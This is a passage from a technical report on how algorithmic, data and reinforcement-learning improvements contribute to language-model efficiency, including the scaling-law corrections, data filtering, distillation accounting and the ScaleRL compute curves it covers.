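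Sanderson and colleagues take the improvement of multi-query and sparse attention at the larger size as confirmation that these methods are compute-dependent. But loss is the wrong test for multi-query attention, which is designed to make inference cheaper. A transformer's attention layer has several units, called heads, and each normally stores its own record of every earlier token. In multi-query attention the heads share one record, so the model reads much less from memory each time it generates a token. In the original tests this cut decoding time from 46 to 3.8 microseconds per token. The method also slightly reduces quality, and a comparison of training losses measures only that reduction, so the rise from 0.67x to 0.93x means that the reduction became smaller.

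The other results are also unclear. At the larger size, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.42, against 3.54 for the baseline. By the study's definition, that should be a gain of at least 1x, but the study lists 0.96x. The supposedly compute-independent changes lost about half their combined gain when the model roughly doubled in size, but two sizes this close together aren't enough to distinguish a trend from noise. The experiments also didn't include an LSTM or mixture of experts.

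These results are more useful for showing how gains combine. Multiplying the separate gains, including 1.06x for FlashAttention in the smaller model, gives predicted totals of 3.65x and 1.92x, only 5–7% above the measured totals. Multiplication may have worked better here because the researchers added new parts to an old model instead of putting old parts into a new one.

### LSTMs against transformers

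Gundlach and colleagues tested for scale dependence directly by training LSTMs, retro transformers and modern transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTMs had 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters, and the transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million. All were trained on web text in passages of 128 tokens, with 40 tokens per parameter. Complete runs used between about 6 × 10^14 and 2 × 10^17 FLOP, calculated with the formula C = 6ND. Separate fits for each architecture gave a loss floor close to 1.9, so the team subtracted 1.9 from the loss throughout.

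| Architecture | Slope |
|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 0.067 |

The modern transformer's gain over the LSTM was 7.9x at a loss of 5.3 and 29x at a stricter threshold. On the published fits, the gain reaches 29x at a loss of about 4.4. An LSTM would need roughly 10^18 FLOP to reach that loss, about ten times the compute of the largest LSTM run, so even the 29x figure relies on some extrapolation.

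Substituting the two slopes into the earlier formula for f(C) gives a gain that grows as C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or C^0.28, so every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by 1.9. Droppo and Elibol also found a steeper curve for transformers in their speech experiments, but the gain grew only as C^0.15. From a starting gain of 7.9x, the slower rate would give a gain of about 70x at the compute of 2023, and the faster rate about 400x.

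Gundlach and colleagues assume the retro and modern transformers have the same slope, and count the difference between them as a constant 1.3x. Their fits give the modern version a slope about 4% steeper. If the steeper slope is real, the 1.3x factor would roughly double at 2023 levels of compute. Swapping AdamW for SGD made little difference to the slope.

### The Kaplan-to-Chinchilla correction

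The other scale-dependent step in the reconstruction corrects how developers divide compute between parameters and data, without changing the architecture or the optimiser. For every tenfold increase in compute (C), Kaplan and colleagues recommended about 5.5x more parameters (N) and about 1.8x more training tokens (D), so N grows as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by about 3.2x, as C^0.5.

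The reconstruction assumes a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Hoffmann's loss formula gives the following results for different ways of spending it:

| Split | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from finite model | Loss from finite data | Total above floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's rule | 50 billion | 43 billion | 0.094 | 0.433 | 0.526 |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 10 billion | 208 billion | 0.160 | 0.278 | 0.438 |
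| Best split under the formula | 6 billion | 370 billion | 0.195 | 0.236 | 0.431 |

Kaplan's rule produces a model that is far too large for its data. With the best split, a developer could reach the same 0.526 with 3.7x less compute.

This gain depends on scale even though the exponents for parameters and data, p and q, are the same under both rules. Kaplan's rule makes models increasingly too large as the budget grows. Tokens increase only as C^0.27, so the data term shrinks as C^(−0.27 × 0.28), or C^(−0.076), about half as fast as the loss falls with a balanced split. If models had always been too large by the same factor, the loss would have been higher by a constant proportion and the gain would have been constant. The two rules give nearly the same result around 10^19 FLOP, but the gain from rebalancing is 1.2x at 10^20, 3.4x at 10^22 and 18x at 10^24.

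These figures assume that developers followed Kaplan's rule exactly, but some did not. At GPT-3's compute, the rule gives about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, and correcting that split would yield an 11x gain. GPT-3 actually had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. By the same formula, the best split would have matched its performance with a third of the compute, a gain of only 3x.

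In a practical test, DeepMind compared Chinchilla with Gopher, its earlier model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla used the same training compute but had a quarter as many parameters and was trained on more than four times as many tokens. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it scored 67.5%, over seven percentage points higher than Gopher.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that Kaplan's team had gone wrong by using one learning-rate schedule for runs of every length. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, checked this by reproducing Kaplan's result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and then correcting the procedure step by step. The exponent below is the power of compute with which the best model size grows:

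| Procedure | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's original procedure | 0.84 |
| Also count the compute of the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also match the learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size, learning rate and an Adam setting, with no decay | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out understated the compute by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. Warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan's team fixed it at 3,000 steps, about 1.6 billion tokens, and some small models should have finished training before that. They needed extra tokens to get through the warm-up, which made the best number of tokens seem to grow too slowly with compute. Matching the learning-rate decay to each run, the correction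 Hoffmann's team had in mind, changed little.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attribute most of the error to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. The team left out embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers and make up much of a small model. When Pearce and Song used Hoffmann's loss formula to simulate models of Kaplan's sizes and left out the embeddings, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's published 0.73. That published value already included a correction for batch size. Porian and colleagues started from the uncorrected result, which may be why they needed more changes to explain it than Pearce and Song did. Both groups agree that the learning-rate decay was not the main cause.

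The corrected rule has held up well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) refitted the original data with three different counts of each model's parameters, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter for all three.

### The total at 2023 compute

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the gains to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and multiplied them:

| Change | Gain | Share of the logarithm |
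|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's split | 352x | 72% |
| Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7x | 16% |
| Mixture of experts (2x) and other components (1.3x) | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360x | 100% |

Scale-dependent changes thus make up 88% of the progress on a logarithmic scale, and the average rate is 2.1x a year. The first version of the paper gave a total of 6,930x, and that figure still appears in the abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026.

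The revised total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho's 22,000x. It leaves out the 3x for datasets and 1.6x for tokenisers that went into the small-scale figure of 76x. Including them would raise the total to about 16,000x, but the 1.6x is doubtful. Byrnes points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that it seems to come from using a tokeniser built for English on text in many languages, a mistake few developers would have made.

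The total also depends on which compute budget is used to represent 2023. The figure of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP comes from Epoch AI's trend line for notable models of all kinds, but GPT-3 had already used about 25 times as much in 2020. At GPT-3's compute, the same fits and Kaplan's rule would give a total of over 20,000x. At 10^16 FLOP, the total may be only about 20x, less than the 32x that a decade of Moore's law would bring. On this account, the same inventions helped developers with large budgets far more than those with small budgets.

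### Progress relative to what

In the earlier example of two methods with different slopes, the yearly rate of progress depended on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues show how large this effect can be with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in compute, each using more than the last. Their efficiency improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but by 0% a year relative to ordinary dense transformers, over which they have a constant 2x advantage.

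The 63% figure follows from the slopes. If compute grows fourfold a year, the transformer's gain over the LSTM grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year when measured from the LSTM's compute budget, and 1.7 when measured from the transformer's.

Both rates are correct, but they use different baselines. The comparison with LSTMs suits a historian asking how much compute the methods of 2012 would need to match today's models. It would badly mislead developers who want to know how much their own methods improved last year, and they should compare with last year's methods instead.

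### How far to trust the reconstruction

Most of the 3,360x gain is extrapolated from beyond the range of the experiments. The runs reached about 10^17 FLOP, while the total applies to a budget 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation heroic and notes that the project had little compute. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, GPUs from 2017.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the result depends on the LSTM's slope. Changing the gap between the LSTM and transformer slopes by a quarter, about 0.006, moves the total to 485x in one direction and 35,860x in the other. The test holds the LSTM's measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, so only the extrapolation changes. Ho's estimate of 22,000x is well inside this range, so the reconstruction is compatible with it, but also with much slower progress.

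Poor tuning could easily cause an error of 0.006 in the LSTM's slope. It would only have to raise the part of the loss above the floor by 3% more for the largest LSTMs than for the smallest. The published margin of ±0.001 on that slope covers only the scatter of points around the fitted curve. The assumed floor matters much less here, because losses above 4 are so far from it that a small error in the floor changes all the slopes by nearly the same proportion.

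The team tried to treat the LSTM fairly. They tuned its learning rate separately at 11 sizes and checked a two-layer version, which was worse at every scale. They also tested the dropout settings from a well-known LSTM recipe. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised a small model's loss from 5.9 to 6.5, so they left it out. But the learning-rate trials used only 5% of the usual tokens, and the best rate for a short run can be too high for a long one. The LSTM's training signal also reached back only 32 tokens, while the transformers could learn from passages of 128. A longer reach might have helped the larger LSTMs more than the smaller ones.

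Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but very little time on LSTMs. Poor training settings can distort a measured exponent. Even Kaplan's well-resourced team, working on transformers, badly misjudged how fast the best model size grows because its settings hurt small models most. SGD also seemed unsuitable for transformers until researchers found the right settings. Better LSTM training recipes could narrow the gap with transformers, although the agreement with Droppo and Elibol makes them less likely to eliminate the difference in slope.

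Scale dependence could also be greater than the reconstruction allows. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the constant 2x for mixture of experts is too low. It cites one study that found a gain of 7x at 10^22 FLOP and another that found 20x at 10^20, with both gains still growing. Replacing 2x with 7x would raise the total to almost 12,000x. However, these gains partly reflect better methods, published after 2023, for choosing the number and size of experts, so they count only partly as progress from 2012 to 2023.

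These experiments miss other kinds of progress. They use passages of 128 tokens, so they can't measure the innovations that let models handle long documents, which *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes as very important. They also miss gains from post-training, which makes models more useful without necessarily lowering their pretraining loss. And because every model trained on the same collection of web text, the 3x figure for better datasets comes entirely from other people's work.

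## Experiments on training data

Developers can improve training data by adding more of it or by choosing it better. Adding tokens is a form of scale. It raises D in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, which lowers the loss but also raises training compute, 6ND, so the model moves along its scaling curve. Choosing better tokens produces a more capable model with the same N, D and compute, so it shifts the curve. The two are linked in practice, because a larger collection of web pages gives developers more to choose from.

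### Why loss can't rank two corpora

A lower loss shows that one architecture is better than another only if both models predict the same text. A model trained on product listings and legal boilerplate would reach a very low loss because such text is easy to predict, but it would be nearly useless. Each corpus also has its own lowest achievable loss and its own rate at which loss falls with scale.

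Chen and colleagues trained the same designs on FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages, and on FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only the more educational ones. Their grown model needs 1.5–1.6x as much compute with FineWeb as with FineWeb-Edu to match the benchmark scores of GPT-3 models. The ordinary transformer's slopes slightly favor FineWeb, at 0.1113 compared with 0.1095 on FineWeb-Edu.

Testing both models on a third text helps a little, but it favours whichever corpus resembles that text. Most studies therefore use benchmarks, but the scores are noisy, and small models can't beat guessing on hard tests. To deal with this, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, first fits a scaling law to how well models predict the text of each benchmark, then converts the law's prediction into accuracy.

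The compute-equivalent gain depends heavily on the benchmark. The study's best selection method gave a 10.4x gain over unfiltered data on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but only 1.8x on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. The average over ten benchmarks was 4.7x. Selection seems to help most when the useful knowledge is concentrated in particular documents and least when nearly any text would teach the skill.

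### Filtering and mixing

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages full of spam, navigation menus and duplicate text. Developers extract the text from each page's code, drop documents that fail simple tests, such as a limit on repetition, and remove near-duplicates. They then score the remaining documents with a small classifier trained on examples of wanted and unwanted text, and keep the highest-scoring ones.

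Until 2024 it was hard to say which of these steps mattered, because every group changed its architecture and training settings along with its data. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) fixed the training recipe and varied only the data. It released 240 trillion tokens of raw text and reported 416 experiments with models of 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Better text extraction alone raised the average benchmark score by at least 2.5 points. A 7-billion-parameter model scored between 35% and 44% on MMLU, depending on the choice of classifier. The best classifier was a very simple one that uses pairs of neighbouring words. Human judgements of quality were a poor guide to which text improved the models.

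The final dataset contains 3.8 trillion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion of them scored 64% on MMLU, close to the 66% of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which used 6.6 times as much compute. That factor overstates the value of the data because the two models are nearly the same size. Almost all of Llama's extra compute therefore went into training on more tokens, far past the point where a model of that size still learns quickly.

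Mixing means choosing the proportions of web pages, code, scientific papers and other sources. Some developers tune them in small trial runs, while others adjust them during training. The right mixture depends on the goal. When the Apple researchers selected web documents that resembled the code on GitHub, their model's average score on ten benchmarks fell from 56.0 to 52.3, because none of the benchmarks involved programming.

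They also tested selecting documents specifically for the benchmarks, using a method called benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR). It scores each document by its similarity to the closest question in the benchmarks' training sets. Models trained on the highest-scoring tenth of documents needed 1.8–2.8x less compute than models trained on the best existing datasets. But on 39 other benchmarks the same selection came third, with 44.2 points against 46.3 for Li and colleagues' filter. Targeting those 39 instead raised the score on them to 46.4 and still matched or beat the older filters on the original ten. Part of the apparent improvement in data quality therefore comes from a closer match between the training data and the benchmarks.

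### How the best filter depends on compute

Li and colleagues found that datasets ranked in much the same order at every scale. The ranking of ten methods at 6.9 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with the ranking at 412 million and 0.98 with the ranking at 2.8 billion. However, they enlarged the pool of raw text along with the training run, so that the training tokens always came to about 1.8% of the pool. Even a strict filter therefore always left enough text to train on, but the amount of text on the real web doesn't grow in proportion to compute budgets.

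With a fixed pool, the best filter loosens as compute grows. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* compared models trained on the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of documents, and fitted the best share to keep as

share kept (in %) = 4 × 10^(−5) · C^0.25

Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the best share of the pool to keep by 1.8. The strictest filter worked best below 10^21 FLOP, and according to the fits, keeping 30% is best beyond 10^23. Extending the formula would put the best share at 100% by about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute of the largest known run, although the power law may well break down before then. The pool had already been lightly filtered, so keeping all of it is different from training on the raw web. None of these models was trained on the same text more than once, which suggests that large models can learn more from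 messy documents than small ones can.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) sampled 670 million tokens from a raw crawl, made five filtered versions that kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the sample, and trained models on the raw and filtered text for as many epochs as still helped. They compared the models by their average loss on three other collections of text. At 15 million parameters, four of the five filtered versions remained better than the raw text. From 330 million parameters upward, the raw text eventually became better than all five. Even documents whose words had been shuffled at random improved a 330-million-parameter model after about 11 billion tokens of training, presumably because related words still appeared together.

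The amount of training needed for raw text to outperform filtered text rises steeply with the size of the pool. A 1-billion-parameter model needed about one epoch with a pool of 670 million tokens, three with 2 billion and ten with 10 billion. Extrapolating to all 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that raw Common Crawl will overtake RefinedWeb, a moderately filtered version, near 10^30 FLOP. That is 2,000 times the compute of the largest known training run, and the extrapolation covers a 24,000-fold increase in pool size. They expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is the bottleneck, as it currently is everywhere.

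The 10^30 figure is rough, but both studies suggest that the gain from a strict filter, unlike the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, shrinks as compute grows. Filtering gains measured on small models therefore probably overstate the value of filtering at the frontier.

### Pruning and the power law

In theory, choosing data well could steepen the scaling curve as well as shift it. When developers add examples at random, each new one is more likely than the last to repeat what the model has already learned, so error falls slowly. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) showed that error could fall faster than any power of dataset size, perhaps exponentially, if developers could rank examples well enough to know which to discard at every dataset size. In the paper's experiments, image classifiers trained on pruned versions of three datasets, including ImageNet, improved faster than a power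 law.

*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) found that methods which score each example and keep the best ones do badly when they keep 30% or less of the data, which is the range where the faster improvement should appear.

No published experiment on large language models seems to have reproduced the effect. BETR keeps only a tenth of its pool and does very well, but its advantage over other filters looks like a constant factor from 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP, so it changes the offset. Pruning this heavily also requires a large surplus of text, and the supply of human-written text is limited.

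### Synthetic data

Models can also write training text. In the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, Nvidia researcher Tramel (2026) describes how this practice has changed. Microsoft's 2023 model Phi-1 learned partly from about 7 billion tokens of synthetic textbooks and rivalled models ten times its size at programming. This approach is hard to extend to trillions of tokens because someone has to list everything a model should know. Developers have since moved towards rephrasing, in which a model rewrites existing web pages in a clearer or different form while keeping the facts.

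Rephrased text works best as a supplement to ordinary web text. Tramel cites a study of over 1,000 models in which purely synthetic text was no better than web text, but a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same performance 5–10x faster. The rewriting model doesn't need to be strong. For BeyondWeb, a large synthetic dataset, a model with 3 billion parameters produced text as useful as that from a model with 8 billion. Rewriting in several styles matters more than the model's strength, since the benefit of a single style levels off during training.

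Tramel's figures for BeyondWeb also include the compute used to generate the text. The table shows the compute required for an 8-billion-parameter model to reach the accuracy it would get from training on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, an ordinary web dataset.

| | RedPajama | BeyondWeb, 8B generator | BeyondWeb, 3B generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 180 billion | 23.2 billion | 23.2 billion |
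| Training compute (FLOP) | 8.6 × 10^21 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| Compute to write the text (FLOP) | 0 | 3.7 × 10^20 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| Gain, counting both | 1x | 5.8x | 6.9x |

The gain would be 7.8x if we ignored the compute used to generate the rewritten pages. The generator also has to read the original pages. If these are as long as the rewritten versions, the gain with the smaller generator falls to about 6.2x. None of these figures includes the compute used to train the generator. Training it on a trillion tokens would have taken 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, twice as much as the whole RedPajama run.

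### Distillation and the teacher's compute

The same accounting problem is more serious for distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". The teacher provides more information than ordinary pretraining text because it gives a probability for every possible token, not just the token that came next. The student therefore also learns which other tokens the teacher considered likely. Developers without access to those probabilities can train the student on text the teacher has written.

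Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which was trained to imitate the 2018 language model BERT and kept 97% of its capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Counting only DistilBERT's training, that looks like a gain of about 33x. Including BERT's training brings the total to 103% of BERT's compute for a slightly worse model, so the gain disappears. Dividing BERT's compute among ten such models, as when several models train on the same generated text, would bring the gain back to nearly 8x.

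Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, worked out the full cost. With the usual approximations, a student with N_S parameters that learns from D_S tokens, and a teacher with N_T parameters that learned from D_T tokens, need

C = 6·N_S·D_S + 2·N_T·D_S + 6·N_T·D_T

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's predictions. It uses compute to train the student, to run the teacher on the student's text, and to train the teacher itself. Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and fitted a formula for the student's loss. When they counted the teacher's training, the best student always had a higher loss than a model of the same size trained without a teacher on the same total compute. Distillation gave a lower loss only if the teacher already existed or had other uses, and only up to a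 compute budget that grows with the size of the student. A better teacher didn't always lower the student's loss, because beyond some point the student could no longer imitate it well.

Most published compute figures exclude the compute used by the teacher model. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), for example, excludes the compute for paraphrasing its training text, on the grounds that developers can do this separately from training. That makes sense when measuring how long a training run takes, but the paraphrasing still uses compute. An analyst who compares such a model with older ones will count the teacher's contribution as software progress.

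This also complicates the idea of effective compute. A 10x architectural gain would let the leading developer train a model equivalent to one with ten times its compute. Distillation can let a company behind the frontier reproduce last year's best model with a tenth of the compute, but, as Epoch AI points out, it doesn't make a better model possible, because the student depends on a teacher that has already been trained. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, takes the short lag of open models behind the frontier, about four months, as a sign that data drives progress. Followers can collect training data by querying a rival's public model, but they can't copy the rival's training techniques that way. However, followers also have good researchers, so the short lag is only weak evidence.

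### Millidge's argument

Beren Millidge (2025) makes the broadest case for data in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Forecasters usually divide AI progress into compute and a remainder they call algorithmic. Millidge thinks that most of the remainder is better data, and that forecasters should count it separately. His main example is Qwen3, a 2025 Chinese model that performs far better than Meta's 2023 model Llama 2, despite having almost the same architecture and training method. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 learned from a great deal of synthetic mathematics, code and question-and-answer text. To show how much AI labs spend on data, Millidge also cites Scale AI and Surge AI, two suppliers that each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from labs.

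He likens the trend to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the twentieth century, because developers increasingly train models for the kinds of questions used to test them. Llama 2 probably still knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008 than newer models do, but nobody tests for that. This fits the BETR results, but it also makes the claim harder to interpret, since some of the progress would vanish if the tests changed.

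Qwen3 does not isolate the effect of better data, because its dataset was also larger, and the extra tokens count as scale. Millidge acknowledges that he offers experience more than detailed evidence. Epoch AI finds the argument plausible but incomplete, because some statistical studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

The reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues doesn't settle the matter either. In an online discussion of Millidge's essay, one reader noted that a naive reading of the reconstruction's first version would limit data's contribution to 3x in 11 years, because algorithms explained nearly everything else. The reader objected to that reading because the reconstruction measures gains in loss, while better data is especially likely to improve performance on tasks. A co-author agreed that the relation between loss and task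 performance is poorly understood, and added that the team does not claim to show how much data has improved capabilities in general. Better data could therefore have raised benchmark scores a great deal without affecting the reconstruction's figures.

Millidge proposed training an old and a new architecture on an old and a new dataset, with the same compute, to see whether the change in architecture or the change in data matters more.

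### Crossing recipes with corpora

Patel and Han published an experiment of this kind in September 2026. They chose a public training recipe and a public corpus to represent each stage of progress from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and include changes to the optimiser, normalisation, position encoding and starting weights. The corpora run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages recommended by Reddit users, to UltraFineWeb, which was filtered with a classifier that predicts which documents will improve a model.

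They trained models at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, all with the same tokeniser and passage length. For each pairing of recipe and corpus, they used loss on held-out text from that corpus to find the best model size at each budget. Loss is a valid measure here because it is never compared across corpora. They then scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice.

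| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 1.51x | 12.0x |
| Better model recipe | 1.24x | 3.7x |
| Both together | 1.57x | about 15x |

Patel and Han summarise this as 3.24 times more gain from data than from models, which is 12.0 divided by 3.7. If the gains multiplied, data would account for about two thirds of the total on a logarithmic scale, where the two contributions add up.

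But the separate gains don't multiply, since the product of 12.0 and 3.7 is 44, about three times the joint gain of 15x. Random error is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because multiplying the low ends of the published ranges for the separate gains still gives about 26x, while the high end for the joint gain is about 20x. Patel and Han still describe the two sources as mostly independent, because adding a fixed effect for each recipe to one for each corpus explains 88% of the variance in scores.

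These findings are compatible because benchmark points and factors of compute are different units. Suppose a new recipe adds 2 points at every compute budget, new data adds 4, and the two together add 6. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer can cut the budget before losing the added points. If a 4x cut lowers the score by 2 points, a 10x cut by 4 and a 16x cut by 6, the separate gains are 4x and 10x, but the joint gain is 16x rather than their product, 40x. When improvements in score add, the compute-equivalent gains multiply only if every tenfold cut lowers the score by the same number of points.

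The 88% also describes the average over 49 pairings, each run once at the same budget of 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. The unexplained 12% of the variance corresponds to a typical error of about a third of the spread in scores, which is easily enough to matter for the pairing that determines the joint gain, the newest recipe with the newest corpus.

If all three gains start from the 2019 recipe and corpus, the division of credit depends on which change comes first. If the data improves first, it contributes 12.0x, or 92% of the 15x gain, and the new recipe adds only 1.25x. If the recipe improves first, it contributes 3.7x and the data adds about 4x, or 52% of the gain. Data contributes more in either order, which supports Millidge, at least for small models and tests of this type.

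An independent guess by Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, also ranks better data above better learning algorithms. Nanochat, a small open project, matches GPT-2's benchmark score at about a six-hundredth of the original training cost. Byrnes attributes roughly 8x of this reduction to better data, 5x to better learning algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and systems engineering.

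Patel and Han are rightly cautious about applying their result to frontier models. Their largest training run used 50 million times less compute than the largest known run. Small models have little capacity to spare, so they benefit most from careful filtering, and the filtering experiments suggest that this benefit shrinks with scale. The benchmarks also favour some corpora. The Pile, which contains patents, legal opinions and code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because little of that material helps with everyday multiple-choice questions.

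Their estimate for model recipes may be too low because they tuned mainly the learning rate and left out better tokenisers, cheaper inference and most of the benefit of handling long documents. More importantly, they argue that much research on models, such as stability fixes, has made larger amounts of compute usable, and an experiment at 10^19 FLOP captures almost none of that benefit.

The gains from data are also limited, because most of the corpora are different selections from the same Common Crawl, and selecting from a fixed archive can improve the data only so much. The experiment did not include synthetic text, expert-written examples or the practice environments used in reinforcement learning, where developers now look for new data.

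## Reinforcement learning and reasoning

Since late 2024, developers have also made large gains by using reinforcement learning (RL) on checkable tasks, such as competition mathematics or code that must pass a set of tests. This training stage starts from problems instead of text, and it reinforces the attempts that succeed. Developers use it mainly to teach models to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

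A widely used method, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts. An attempt with reward r has the advantage

(r − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

If 4 of 16 attempts at a problem earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the correct attempts and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

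Pretraining loss doesn't measure the benefit of RL or long reasoning. It measures how well a model predicts a fixed body of text, whereas RL rewards a correct final answer regardless of how the model words the steps. Long reasoning helps because the model can build on its own intermediate results, but when loss is measured, the model only predicts text that someone else wrote. Two models can therefore have equal loss and very different scores on mathematics tests.

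A model's capability now depends on the compute used in pretraining, in RL and in generating each answer. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) tracks the company's newest model along all three. A developer can use more compute at any of these stages or find a method that gets more capability from the same amount. An answer with ten times as many tokens takes roughly ten times the compute.

### A curve with a ceiling

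Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent over 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how scores rise with RL compute. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others. The share of correct attempts, R, followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the score before RL, and A is the ceiling, the score the model would approach with unlimited RL compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. In the standard run, C_mid was 2,542 GPU-hours and B was 1.92. The model there makes 90% of its possible gain in the first 8,000 GPU-hours and 97% in the first 16,000.

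Well beyond C_mid, the gap to the ceiling shrinks as C^(−B), so performance again follows a power law plus a constant, but with a far larger exponent than in pretraining. Doubling RL compute divides the remaining gap by nearly four, whereas doubling pretraining compute removes only 3–10% of the loss above the floor. RL on a fixed set of problems therefore improves performance quickly and then levels off.

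If two RL recipes have the same ceiling and steepness, the better one needs less compute to reach any given score, by a constant factor equal to the ratio of their C_mid values. If the ceilings differ, the compute-equivalent gain is undefined for scores above the lower ceiling.

Khatri and colleagues tested which design choices matter by changing one at a time in a simple baseline, using runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. They combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours.

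| Choice | Effect in the baseline | Effect of reversing it in ScaleRL |
|---|---|---|
| CISPO loss instead of DAPO | Much higher ceiling | Similar ceiling, slower approach |
| 32-bit arithmetic in the last layer | Ceiling rises from 0.52 to 0.61 | Little change |
| Ignoring problems with identical rewards | Higher ceiling | Similar ceiling |
| Generating attempts without pauses for training | Similar ceiling, faster approach | Similar ceiling, slower approach |
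| Method of normalising advantages | Little difference | Similar ceiling |

The loss function matters because the chips that generate the attempts run a slightly older copy of the model than the chips that train it. Training corrects for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. DAPO excludes tokens whose ratio has already moved too far, while CISPO caps the weight but still uses every token in training. The two groups of chips also run different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using 32-bit arithmetic helps correct this mismatch.

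In ScaleRL, reverting any single ingredient changed the ceiling by no more than the error margin of 0.02. Several of the ingredients probably fix the same instabilities, so removing one does little while the others remain. The 32-bit arithmetic still helped a larger model, Llama 4 Scout. As in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments on architectures, the value of a component depends on the rest of the recipe. Some gains also depend on measuring compute in GPU-hours. Generating attempts without pauses speeds up training largely because fewer chips sit idle, so much of that gain would disappear if compute were measured in FLOP.

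Larger settings did raise the ceiling:

| ScaleRL run | Ceiling A | C_mid (GPU-hours) | Steepness B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 billion parameters | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Longer answers, about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Larger batches | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

A model trained with longer answers learns more slowly but ends up better. If the score before RL is between 0.2 and 0.4, the fitted curves for standard and longer answers cross at roughly 28,000 to 40,000 GPU-hours. A laboratory that stopped its comparison at 16,000 GPU-hours would choose standard answers, which have the lower ceiling.

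Khatri and colleagues checked their curves by fitting the first half of a run and predicting the second. Their largest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours, followed the prediction closely. This test is easier than it sounds, because on the fitted curve the model had made 93% of its possible gain by the halfway point and 98% by the end. The choice of curve still mattered, since an ordinary power law fitted to the same half predicted a ceiling of 1.0, a perfect score, but the run levelled off near 0.65.

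### Later work on the curve

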